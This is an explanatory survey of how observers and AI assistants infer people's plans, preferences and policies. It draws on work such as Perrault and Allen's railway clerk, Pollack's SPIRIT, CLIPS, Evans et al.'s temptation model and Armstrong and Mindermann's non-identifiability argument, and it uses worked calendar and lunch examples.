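Each step is plausible but not certain. In the second, for example, the passenger might want the opposite to be true. The program therefore rates the possible interpretations, and it lowers the rating of any in which a person acts to bring about something she believes is already true. If the passenger already knows that the clerk has the timetable, she has no reason to ask whether he knows the time, so he should read the question as a request. Perrault and colleagues also favor interpretations that lead to an expected goal,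 such as boarding a train.

Perrault and Allen (1980), in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, tested the program by having it play a railway clerk. They chose a station because conversations there are short and passengers have few goals. They report that the program can handle all the examples in their paper. These examples demonstrate the program but don't measure how well it would understand the public.

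### Why it helps that she wants to be understood

A parent leaving a child at the station might also ask, "Do you know when the train leaves?" The parent only wants to hear that the child knows, so if the child answers "Yes, at 3:15", the time is a helpful extra. The passenger at the desk, however, intends the clerk to work out that she wants the time. If he can't supply it, he can answer a plain yes-or-no question with "No", but if she has requested the time, he should explain why he can't give it.

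Allen and Perrault represent this difference with two versions of each inference rule. In the simple version, if a person wants to do something, she plausibly wants its effects. In the other version, if she wants the clerk to recognize that she intends to do something, she plausibly also wants him to recognize that she intends its effects.

Perrault and Allen take from the philosopher Paul Grice the idea that a request succeeds only if the hearer recognizes what the speaker intends. In one of Grice's examples, a man throws a coin out of the window so that a greedy person in the room will run out after it. The trick may work, but the man hasn't communicated that he wants the other person to leave.

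The passenger therefore has a reason to choose words that let this clerk work out her plan. He can assume that she means him to draw any inference that follows from knowledge they share. This is intended recognition, whereas the observer of the blocks had to rely on keyhole recognition. A few words can be enough because she would have said more if she had thought he needed it.

The clerk can also ask the traveller what she means, whereas an observer of the blocks could only wait for another move. "When is the Windsor train?" could come from someone travelling to Windsor or from someone meeting a friend arriving from there. In an example from Perrault and colleagues, the clerk can't tell which, so he replies, "The train to Windsor?" When the passenger says yes, he tells her 3:15.

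### Plans based on mistaken beliefs

To infer the plan, the clerk has to know how actions depend on one another, for example that passengers have to reach the gate before they can board. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors*, noticed that Allen's rules do not specify who has this knowledge. Allen's program has a single set of facts about actions and treats them as the beliefs of both the clerk and the passenger.

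Suppose someone says, "I want to talk to Kathy. Do you know the phone number at the hospital?" The listener knows that Kathy has already gone home. If he assumes that the speaker shares his beliefs, he can't see how phoning the hospital would help her talk to Kathy, so he may fail to find any plan behind the question. A helpful listener would tell her that Kathy has left, because with only the number she will make a useless call.

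Pollack's solution builds on Bratman's view of plans as states of mind. On her definition, the caller has a plan to talk to Kathy by phoning the hospital if

- she believes that she can phone the hospital,
- she believes that phoning will put her in touch with Kathy,
- she intends to phone, and
- she intends to phone as a way of talking to Kathy.

A plan with several actions also requires the caller to believe that each action plays a part in the plan. None of these beliefs has to be true, so she has a plan even though it can't work.

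The listener still has to make sense of her mistake. Pollack compares the hospital question with "I want to talk to Kathy, so I need to find out how to stand on my head." In both cases, the listener believes that the action won't achieve the goal. But he can explain the hospital question, because phoning a place can reach someone who is there, and the caller evidently thinks that Kathy is there. He has no comparable explanation for the headstand, so the natural response is "Huh?" Pollack therefore requires the observer to find both a set of beliefs and intentions that make up a plan and a further belief that explains why the person expects the plan to work.

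Her program, SPIRIT, answered questions about computer mail in this way. In one example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file by giving only the faculty access to it. But Tom is the system manager, and file restrictions do not apply to the system manager. SPIRIT could point out either fact, depending on which one the user seemed not to know. It was a small demonstration system, and Pollack programmed only a few key examples.

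The same kind of mistake could mislead an assistant that manages a calendar. Suppose a colleague abroad proposes 3 p.m. his time, which is 9 a.m. for the user, and she accepts without converting. An assistant that assumes she knows the meeting is at 9 a.m. for her would count this as evidence that she takes early meetings. But she believed she was accepting an afternoon meeting, so her acceptance is not evidence against a rule of avoiding morning meetings. She may need a warning that the meeting is at 9 a.m. her time.

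### Three plates, then a request for forks and knives

Allen and Perrault's clerk relied mainly on words, while the observer of the blocks relied entirely on actions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that uses both. In one example, a woman puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant works out what to fetch from her words and how many from the plates.

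The system, called CLIPS, assumes that the woman has a goal and has worked out a joint plan for herself and the assistant. She carries out her part, with better actions exponentially more likely, as in the models of goal inference from actions. At times she also mentions a few of the planned steps. CLIPS combines the evidence according to Bayes' rule:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan).

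The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To estimate the last factor, CLIPS runs the joint plan forward several steps and picks out the notable actions, such as handing over a key. It treats small groups of these actions as commands she might give. For each command, a language model estimates how likely she would be to phrase it as she did.

A calculation shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose the woman may be setting the table for two, three or four people, and the meal may require either forks and knives or forks and spoons. All six combinations are equally likely at first. If she is setting it for three, the probability that she puts out three plates before speaking is 0.9. For four people it is 0.1, since she might bring the last plate later, and for two it is 0. The probability that she asks for forks and knives is 0.2 if the meal requires them and 0.01 if it doesn't.

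| Goal | Probability from plates alone | From words alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three places, forks and knives | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Three places, forks and spoons | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Four places, forks and knives | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Four places, forks and spoons | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Two places, forks and knives | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Two places, forks and spoons | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

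CLIPS does not count the assistant's own actions as evidence of what the woman wants. If it did, an assistant that had stood still so far might infer that her goal was one she didn't need help with. A calendar assistant needs the same safeguard. If it declines early meetings for its user and then counts those refusals as hers, it will become increasingly confident that she has a rule against early meetings, even if she has none.

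Once CLIPS has a probability for each goal, it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. This sometimes lets it help without knowing the goal. In one problem, set in a version of the earlier maze of keys and gems, the human player asks the assistant to unlock a red door when there are two. One leads to both gems she might want, so CLIPS unlocks that one. In another problem, she asks for one red key but needs two to reach her gem, and CLIPS picks up both. Like the clerk who gives the gate without being asked, it removes an obstacle she didn't mention.

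Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the maze and 25 in a simulated household, where the goals included setting tables and preparing ingredients. They also had 100 people each judge 15 of the maze problems. The table gives the average probability that each method and the human participants assigned to the true goal.

| Method | Maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
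| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested |
| People | 0.67 | not tested |

A perfect score was impossible, because some problems did not contain enough information to identify the goal. In the maze, CLIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.93 with people's average judgments. It needed 1.26 times as many steps to help the player reach her gem when it relied on words alone, and 1.68 times as many when it relied on actions alone.

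Words were more informative than actions in both settings, as expected if people speak to be understood. But the size of the difference depends on the problems, which the researchers designed to vary in how much each kind of evidence revealed. CLIPS was also assisting simulated people, not real ones. GPT-4V is several generations old and saw only the final picture of each maze, so its low score is weak evidence about current models.

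CLIPS has to consider every possible goal and plan, which becomes impractical when there are many. It also can't ask questions. In *Research Statement*, Xuan, one of its developers, imagines the woman asking for cutlery before putting out any plates. CLIPS would then be uncertain how many people she was expecting, and Xuan suggests that this uncertainty would allow an assistant to ask. Perrault and colleagues had described a clerk who asks clarifying questions as early as 1978, but in the 2024 paper they are still future work.

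### A shopper who asks for other options

CLIPS uses a language model to estimate how a person would express a plan. *Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar estimate to infer what a shopper likes from a conversation in a store. In its example, an assistant suggests blue jeans. The shopper says the size is right but asks for other options, and eventually accepts grey pants.

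Their system, SiPeR, compares two hypotheses for each item in view: that the shopper wants it and that she doesn't. For each item it calculates the ratio

P(what she said | she wants the item) / P(what she said | she does not want it)

and multiplies the ratios from successive turns of the conversation. If she were twice as likely to ask for other options when she wanted the grey pants as when she didn't, her question would double the odds in their favor.

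Nobody knows these probabilities for a particular shopper, so SiPeR approximates them with a fine-tuned model that processes both text and images. It gives the model the scene, the item and a statement such as "The user wants this item", then reads off the probability the model assigns to the shopper's reply. It repeats this with the opposite statement. The model stands in for the shopper's action rule, which is how she chooses what to say. SiPeR relies on the conversation so far to reflect changes in her preferences and keeps no explicit record of them.

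On two collections of store dialogues, SiPeR ranked the right item first in 38.8% and 39.4% of cases, up from 31.9% and 34.0% without the comparison of hypotheses. Its first choice was still wrong about six times in ten, and its estimates may be poor for someone who speaks unusually, such as a shopper who always asks for other options before buying the first thing she saw.

The correct answer in the example is the item the shopper finally accepts, so it is a momentary endorsement. Another part of SiPeR comes closer to inferring a plan. When a shopper in the formal-wear section mentions hiking, this part moves the conversation to the outdoor section. Without it, the system ranked the right item first in 33.7% of cases on the first collection and 30.3% on the second. On the second, removing it hurt performance more than removing the comparison of hypotheses did.

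### "Not today" and "never"

The clerk can infer from a single exchange that the passenger intends to board the 3:15 to Windsor, but not that she goes every Friday or always takes the train. To infer a standing plan or policy, he would need her to state one, such as "I never drive in snow", or give a reason that applies beyond this trip, such as "I've sold my car". The reason "my car is at the garage" applies only until the garage has repaired it.

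The calendar assistant faces the same problem when its user declines a 9 a.m. meeting. How much it can conclude depends on her reply.

| Reply | What the assistant can conclude about other mornings |
|---|---|
| "I'm at the dentist." | Very little |
| "I take my daughter to school then." | She is likely to decline on school days, and to avoid early calls and flights too |
| "I don't do meetings before ten." | She is likely to decline early meetings on any day |
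| "Nine doesn't work." | She may mean only this morning or every morning |

Pollack's account of explanatory beliefs suggests how an assistant can interpret a user's refusal. The assistant looks for the belief that connects the refusal to a reason, and then for the condition on which that reason depends. If a user declines a nine o'clock meeting because she takes her daughter to school, the reason doesn't apply in the school holidays. Without a reason, the refusal is ambiguous. Perrault and colleagues point out that "John wants to take a train" can mean that he wants a particular train or that any train will do. Similarly, the user may object to this meeting or to all nine o'clock meetings.

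Her counter-proposal can be more informative than her refusal. After the three refusals in the earlier calculation, a policy and a temporary reason were equally likely, at 0.45 each. Suppose she now writes, "Could we do nine next Thursday?", and the probability of this is 0.01 under a policy, 0.3 under a temporary reason and 0.1 under neither. The probability of a policy falls to 0.03. If she instead proposes eleven o'clock, with a probability of 0.5 under a policy and 0.2 otherwise, the probability of a policy rises to 0.67.

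Her silence about a policy is weaker evidence. CLIPS assumes that speakers mention only a few important steps because long utterances take effort. A colleague arranging one meeting also doesn't need to know her general rule. She has more reason to mention the rule to an assistant that handles all her invitations.

The assistant also has to consider whom the user is addressing. In another example from Perrault and colleagues, a secretary tells a shady businessman that the tax authorities are on the phone, and he replies, "I'm not here." The secretary understands that he wants to avoid the call, while the caller will presumably hear that he is out. An assistant that reads only the user's replies to colleagues is in the caller's position, and may take a polite excuse such as "I have another appointment" literally. Even the secretary learns only that the businessman wants to avoid this call.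 He might avoid the tax authorities as a general policy, or he might just want time to get his records together.

When two explanations remain, the assistant can ask about one of them, as the clerk does, with a question like "Is that just this week?" It doesn't have to ask at once, because if another early invitation arrives the same week, declining it is appropriate whether she has a policy or a temporary reason. It can ask when an invitation arrives for a later date, when a temporary reason may no longer apply.

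## The walker who passes the doughnut shop, and where inverse planning fails

In inverse planning, an observer infers what someone wants by asking which goals or preferences would make a planner act as that person did. The methods for block-stacking problems work this way and treat wasted moves as random noise or a failure to think ahead. Neither explanation describes a person who sets out to eat well and gives in to temptation on the way.

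Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, examine such a case. A woman named Alice can eat at a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a doughnut shop. She starts along the shortest route to the cafe, which passes the farther doughnut shop, and goes into the doughnut shop.

Her path is inefficient whatever she wanted. She should have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted a doughnut, or kept walking if she wanted a meal at the cafe.

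### Liking, false belief and temptation

At least three explanations fit the path, and an assistant ordering Alice's lunch for the next day would need to know which is right.

| Explanation | What happened | What to order tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | She prefers the doughnuts at the farther branch | Doughnuts from the farther branch |
| False belief | She wanted a doughnut and did not know the nearer branch was open | Doughnuts from the nearer branch |
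| Temptation | She wanted to eat at the cafe until she came close to the doughnuts | A meal from the cafe |

The last order is right only if Alice's view when she set out matters more than her view at the shop door. Bratman would ask which choice she will regret.

A second trip could rule out the false belief if Alice has since seen that the nearer branch is open and still walks to the farther one. But that trip would look the same whether she likes the farther branch best or gives in every time she passes it.

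### Why the doughnut wins at the door

To model temptation, Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting. On this account, a reward loses value as the wait for it grows, steeply at first and then more gradually. A reward worth V on arrival is worth

V / (1 + kd)

to someone who has to wait a time d for it, where k measures her impatience. Such a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

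Suppose a meal at the cafe is worth 10 to Alice, a doughnut is worth 5, and k is 1 with the wait in minutes.

| Option | Wait at the start | Value at the start | Wait at the farther shop's door | Value at the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut, nearer branch | 6 min | 0.71 | | |
| Doughnut, farther branch | 7 min | 0.63 | 0 min | 5.00 |
| Cafe, direct route | 10 min | 0.91 | 3 min | 2.50 |
| Cafe, longer route | 12 min | 0.77 | | |

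At the start, the cafe is the best option. Two minutes before the shop, the doughnut and the meal are worth the same to her, and after that the doughnut is worth more. This reversal could not happen if each minute of waiting reduced every reward by the same percentage, because the meal always comes three minutes after the doughnut, so their relative value would stay fixed.

Alice is what economists call a naive discounter. She expects to rank her options at the door as she ranks them now, so she doesn't expect to stop for a doughnut on the direct route. A sophisticated discounter, whom Evans and colleagues call Beth, has the same preferences but predicts her own change of mind. She knows that she would stop for a doughnut on the direct route, and at the start that outcome is worth only 0.63 to her. That leaves the longer route to the cafe, at 0.77, and the nearer doughnut shop, at 0.71, so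 she takes the longer route. If the longer route took 14 minutes instead of 12, its value would fall to 0.67 and she would go to the nearer doughnut shop.

Alice's lapse is evidence of how much she likes the cafe. With these distances and this k, she would have set out for it only if the meal was worth more than about 7.9, and she would have walked past the doughnuts if the meal was worth more than 20. An observer who assumed she was efficient would have concluded only that she likes doughnuts.

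### What a detour reveals

Beth's longer route is hard to explain by her taste in food. If she wanted the cafe and felt no temptation, she would take the direct route and save two minutes. If she wanted a doughnut, she would go to the nearer branch. The detour makes sense if she expects to give in at the shop door and has decided to avoid it. Doing this on one day is a plan, but doing it whenever she eats out is a policy of self-control, much like the one-glass rule of Bratman's diner.

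She may instead have taken the longer route because she enjoys the walk, or because she was heading for the noodle shop on that route and didn't know it was closed. More detours will not distinguish a policy from a love of walking, but her route on a day when the doughnut shop is closed might. Suppose the prior probability is 0.2 that she has the policy, 0.2 that she likes the longer walk, and 0.6 that neither is true. She makes the detour with probability 0.9 in the first two cases and 0.05 in the third. After one detour, the policy and the love of walking each have a probability of 0.46. Then the doughnut shop closes for a day and she takes the direct route. If the probability that she takes it on such a day is 0.8 under the policy, 0.1 if she likes the walk, and 0.95 otherwise, the probability of the policy rises to 0.76.

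Research on self-control suggests that such detours may be common. *Beyond resistance* (2026) describes studies that followed people through their daily lives. People with high self-control reported fewer conflicts between their desires and goals, but they were not necessarily better at resisting a desire in the moment. Avoiding temptation is one way to have fewer conflicts, but not the only one. If Beth's policy works, an observer will rarely see her struggle, so they have to notice which routes she avoids.

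A bias can also make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person near a hole can move to safety or try to reach a reward at the risk of falling in. A rational person moves to safety whichever reward she prefers, so her move doesn't show her preference, but an over-optimistic person shows hers by heading for the reward she values more.

### What human observers concluded

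Evans and colleagues built a program that jointly infers a walker's preferences, beliefs and impatience, and whether she is naive or sophisticated. They compared its inferences with those of people who saw the same paths.

In one experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips suggesting that the walker preferred the cafe, and learned that she knew the area. They then rated several explanations of either Alice's path or Beth's. The highest-rated explanation for Alice's path was that she gave in to temptation, and the highest-rated one for Beth's was that she avoided it.

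In another, people saw a single path with no earlier trips and were not told that the walker knew the area. Thirty-one people wrote explanations for a path like Alice's and 40 for one like Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked temptation lower. Temptation fits the path only if the cafe's value is within a limited range, whereas a preference for the farther branch fits more easily. So observers can interpret the same path differently depending on what they already know about the walker.

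In the last experiment, 50 people saw three trips by one walker, who chose doughnuts twice and made a detour to the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people thought she did. A version of the program that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and could explain the detour only as noise.

The 54% figure has a margin of error of seven points, so people were close to evenly divided. The walker was a drawing on a grid, so there was no fact about her that either the people or the program could get right. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than agreement with human judgment.

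### Three walkers who act identically

The program could detect temptation because its designers had specified which weaknesses to look for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could conclude without that information.

They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation, and the planner turns those scores into behavior. The person's skill, biases and mistakes all belong to the planner. They assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which is the best evidence that behavior could provide.

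Even then, very different pairs fit. Here are three for Alice.

| Planner | Score for what Alice does | Score for anything else | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest score |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores and follows a fixed list of Alice's actions |

All three walk toward the cafe at first and go into the farther shop when they reach it. An assistant could use any of the three to predict where Alice will eat, but to help her it would have to know which one is right, because the perfect planner is getting exactly what she wants, the perverse one is getting the opposite, and nothing matters to the indifferent one. Even a reward function in which Alice craves noodles can fit her behavior, because a planner that ignores its scores can be combined with any scores.

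Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every score leaves the best action unchanged. An observer can resolve some others by watching a person in enough different places, but watching Alice in another town wouldn't help here because the three pairs predict the same behavior from her in every possible town.

The obvious response is that the perverse and indifferent planners are absurdly contrived, and that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Their argument has three steps:

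1. Any pair that fits Alice can be used to generate her behavior, by running the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behavior itself.
2. Each pair in the table adds only a few lines to that description, such as "give a score of 1 to whatever she does". So all three are close to the simplest pairs possible.
3. Any realistic pair has a twin of almost equal length, made by reversing both the scores and the way the planner responds to them. So simplicity cannot even show whether Alice likes doughnuts or hates them.

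These results hold for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person is longer than the contrived ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. If they are right, a preference for simplicity makes the problem worse by favoring the contrived accounts. Under a standard version of this preference, each extra bit of program halves the prior probability, so an account 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. Observing behavior can't make up the difference, because all of these accounts predict the same behavior.

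A poker game in their paper shows how opposite wants can explain the same action without a contrived planner. A player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. We could tell which she wants if we knew how she reached her decision, but we can't tell from the call alone.

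### Assumptions that separate them

People judge one another's wants and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what is reasonable to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

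A modest assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the perverse planner, who does as badly as possible at every step, but not the indifferent one, because a person who wants nothing can't fail to get what she wants. To rule out the indifferent planner, the observer also has to assume that Alice's behavior depends on her wants, so that she would have walked somewhere else if she had wanted something else. To rule out the perfect planner in the table, he can assume that people care about outcomes such as lunch and don't attach a separate reward to each step.

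Under these assumptions, liking, false belief and temptation all remain possible explanations. One way to choose between them is to watch the same person in many situations and learn how she plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who has seen many of her projects could learn that she underestimates how long things take, rather than conclude that she enjoys late nights.

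Consistency across tasks does not solve the problem by itself, because a person can plan perversely in every task. So Shah and colleagues tried two further assumptions. Under the first, the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. Under the second, it knows none of her wants, but starts by assuming that she plans perfectly and adjusts from there.

They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around a grid, some of whom were noisy, impatient or overconfident. A program inferred each person's rewards, then planned on her behalf. The table gives the reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

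| Simulated person | Assume perfect planning | Assume noisy planning | Learn planning, some wants known | Learn planning, no wants known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Noisy but unbiased | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy naive discounter | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

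Learning how people plan did better on average than assuming how they plan. But when the observer knew none of the person's wants and did not start by assuming perfect planning, the average fell to 2.6%, which is roughly what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about the method because its neural network planned only approximately. For simulated people who planned perfectly, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score to 98.1%, and they thought approximate planning lost more accuracy than learning biases gained. But the exact planner averaged only 71.9% across all 12 kinds of simulated people, because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones. Each simulated person also had the same bias in every task, whereas a real person may underestimate how long a paper will take but accurately estimate how long her walk to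 lunch will take.

An observer can also look for more revealing decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies choices between two options when the person is unsure of the facts, and finds that greater uncertainty makes her preferences easier to identify. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. She evidently considers getting wet about four times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. If every forecast were certain, she would carry it on rainy days and leave it at home on dry ones, and nobody could tell how much she minded either mistake. The paper shows that, under some assumptions about the person, such choices can identify her preferences exactly even when she does not decide optimally.

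### Asking the walker

The most natural way to find out why Alice went in is to ask her. If she says "I was trying to get to the cafe", temptation becomes much more likely than a preference for the farther branch.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, though, speaking is one more kind of behavior, and the perverse planner and the indifferent one would both give the same answer she does. Her answer helps only if the observer assumes that people usually say what they mean and know something about what they want. The railway clerk made the same assumption about his passengers, and it worked well for him. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions, and that they have blind spots about their own biases.

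The timing of the assistant's question also matters. Like Bratman's diner, Alice would sincerely give one answer beforehand and another at the shop door, and the assistant couldn't learn from either which one she would stand by. "I keep doing this, and I wish I didn't" would be more useful, because it covers more than one lunch and shows which answer she endorses. Evans and colleagues similarly point out that a model may correctly predict every cigarette smoked by someone who wants to quit and still be wrong about what that person values.

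### When the model of behavior is slightly wrong

No observer will have an exact model of how a person's wants lead to her behavior. Machine-learning researchers call inferring rewards from behavior "inverse reinforcement learning." In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a small error in the model of behavior can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. They note that few researchers had studied this question, although the standard models are well known not to match human behavior.

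Some errors do little harm. Suppose a person chooses better actions exponentially more often, but the observer is wrong about how reliably she does so. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), her behavior is exactly what the observer's model would predict for a person with the reward

(true reliability / assumed reliability) × true reward,

as long as this is within the range of rewards that the observer considers. The reason is that her choices depend only on reliability multiplied by reward. If her reliability is 2 and the observer assumes 1, he will think that she cares twice as much about everything. Her order of preference comes out right, and so do the trade-offs she would make among her own wants. He would go wrong if he compared the strength of her wants with someone else's.

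Assuming that she makes no errors at all is much worse. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, an observer that assumed this about noisy but unbiased people earned only 8.5% of the maximum reward, because it had to explain every slip as something the person wanted.

Allowing for random slips is not always enough either. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out that a model of noisy choice leads to the right conclusions in the long run only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Alice may buy a doughnut every time she passes the shop, even though it is the worse choice for her. More data would then only make the observer surer that she prefers doughnuts.

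The calculation can also go wrong without any warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of behavior is wrong, the method still produces a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own.

The observer can also be wrong about the person's circumstances. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that a mistake about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider records that omit something the person could see. Suppose a neighbor tells Alice outside the doughnut shop that the cafe has closed early. Her phone records her route but not the conversation, so she appears to have skipped the cafe because she gave in to temptation. Benac and colleagues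 developed a way to estimate how much a record may be missing, and tested it on simulated navigation, simulated cancer treatment and real intensive care data. A calendar assistant has the same problem when its user hears in the corridor that a meeting has become pointless.

Better models do help. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioral psychology and found large errors in the inferred rewards when the model was wrong, and smaller errors when it was closer to the truth.

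### Keeping to a restaurant that is now farther away

Alice abandons her plan when a tempting option comes close. People also do the reverse, keeping to a plan after another option has become better. This behavior is equally hard to explain with a reward-maximizing model.

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, asked 50 students to guide a hungry figure across a grid to either of two equally distant, equally good restaurants in as few steps as possible. The students knew that the figure would sometimes drift off course at random and that they could earn extra money for efficiency.

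In the last round, the drift was deliberate rather than random. As soon as a student made a move that favored one restaurant, the program pushed the figure so that the other was closer. Thirty-five of the 50 students still went to the restaurant they had first headed for. A simulated player that maximized its expected reward never did so in 50 runs. In questionnaires afterwards, no student reported noticing anything unusual about the final push.

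An observer who assumes reward maximization will misread these students. Suppose one of them continues to restaurant A although it is now two steps farther than B. The observer starts by considering three possibilities equally likely: A is worth three steps more to her than B, the two are worth the same, or B is worth three steps more. If the observer assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the probability that she continues to A is 0.73, 0.12 and 0.01 respectively. The observer therefore becomes 85% confident that she prefers A. But if people who like both restaurants equally continue 70% of the time, as they did in the experiment, the probability that she prefers A is only 51%.

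The reward-maximizing observer mistakes her plan to eat at A for a preference for A, which affects what an assistant does next. A preference would be a reason to send her there tomorrow, but the plan ends once she has eaten. Cheng and colleagues advise caution in using reward-maximizing models to represent human planning, especially when a person has conflicting desires.

The goal recognition methods for block-stacking problems would predict that she keeps going, because they assume a single goal from the start. Having a single goal from the start does not explain another of the experiments, in which twenty people came to crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and the other, equally short, left both reachable. When they reached the crossroads after four steps, they chose the path to a single restaurant about 86% of the time. Someone who had only picked a goal would have had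 no reason to avoid the other path, since it led there too. Like Beth, they seem to have preferred a route that removed the alternative, though here neither restaurant was more tempting.

People also planned beyond the next step. In a game where a new target appeared whenever a player reached one of the two on the screen, players tended to go next to the target that was already there, even when the new one was equally close. They took about 405 milliseconds to set off toward a new target, compared with 353 for the older one. But this commitment was limited, since they chose the older target in only 17% of cases when it was five steps farther away than the new one. They chose the new target in 4% of cases when it was five steps farther away than the older one.

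It is uncertain why people stick to their plans in such easy tasks. Doing so saves the effort of making a new plan, but finding the nearer of two restaurants on an empty grid takes little effort. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may also have learned to make their intentions clear to others, and may do so even when alone. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, call this imagined audience a "social inner eye". Cheng and colleagues also mention a follow-up study in which players persisted more when someone was watching.

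Commitment makes a plan easier to infer. When Cheng and colleagues ran an inverse-planning program on the recorded paths, it identified people's destinations several steps sooner than those of simulated reward maximizers. This advantage depends on the person having had time to form a plan. In an online version of the experiment, people who reached the crossroads after four steps chose the path to a single restaurant 64% of the time, but those who began at the crossroads chose it only 34% of the time. The people who began there preferred to keep both restaurants within reach, so an observer at that point had little evidence of which one they would choose.

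## How far people act on their own intentions in diary and survey studies

The students who kept heading for their first restaurant had chosen it only seconds earlier. But most plans and policies have to last for weeks or years, despite other people's demands and the person's own bad habits. An observer who infers a policy from behavior relies on people doing what they intend, and psychologists have measured how far they do.

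### What a stated intention predicts

Researchers typically ask people how strongly they intend to do something, such as exercise regularly, and later measure what they did. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reviews this research. In an earlier analysis of 422 studies, Sheeran found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and later behavior, where 0 would mean that intentions didn't help predict behavior and 1 that they predicted it perfectly.

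Intentions here account for 28% of the variance in behavior, which is the square of the correlation. Inauen et al. (2016), in *Intention-Behavior Relations*, put the usual range at 20 to 30%. Because variance is an average of squared errors, knowing people's intentions reduces the typical prediction error by less than 28%. For example, if a researcher who guesses the same number of weekly runs for everyone is typically wrong by 2.0 runs, knowing each person's intentions would reduce that error to 1.7.

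The link between intentions and behavior is weaker in experiments that try to change people's intentions. Webb and Sheeran pooled these experiments and found that a medium-to-large change in intentions led to a change in behavior of only 0.36 standard deviations, or about 0.7 runs a week in the same example.

Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act and don't, rather than from people who act without intending to. The table shows how 100 people might divide, using invented counts that produce a correlation of 0.53. The names are standard, and *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* sets them out in a similar table.

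| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to act | 34 (inclined actors) | 26 (inclined abstainers) |
| Did not intend to act | 2 (disinclined actors) | 38 (disinclined abstainers) |

An assistant has to reason in the opposite direction, from conduct to intention. Of the 36 people who acted, 34 (94%) had intended to, so acting is strong evidence of an intention in this example. Failing to act is weak evidence against one, because 26 of the 64 people who did nothing (41%) had also intended to act.

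This pattern depends on the behavior. People seldom go running or give up butter unless they intend to, but they decline nine o'clock meetings for many reasons. Declining one is therefore weaker evidence of a policy against such meetings than going running is of an intention to run.

The surveys also don't measure exactly what Bratman means by an intention. *From Intention to Enactment*, a study of leisure-time exercise, uses three questions about the next month: what exercise people intend to do, what exercise they plan to do, and how likely they think they are to exercise. The answer to the third is a forecast, and someone with a firm policy of exercising may still give a low one because she knows her own weaknesses.

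A single answer can also mix a policy with a passing mood. Inauen et al. discuss a study that asked hospital workers whether they intended to eat a low-fat diet and asked three months later what they had eaten. A worker's answer would reflect both her general inclination and any extra resolve she felt because she weighed a pound more than usual that day.

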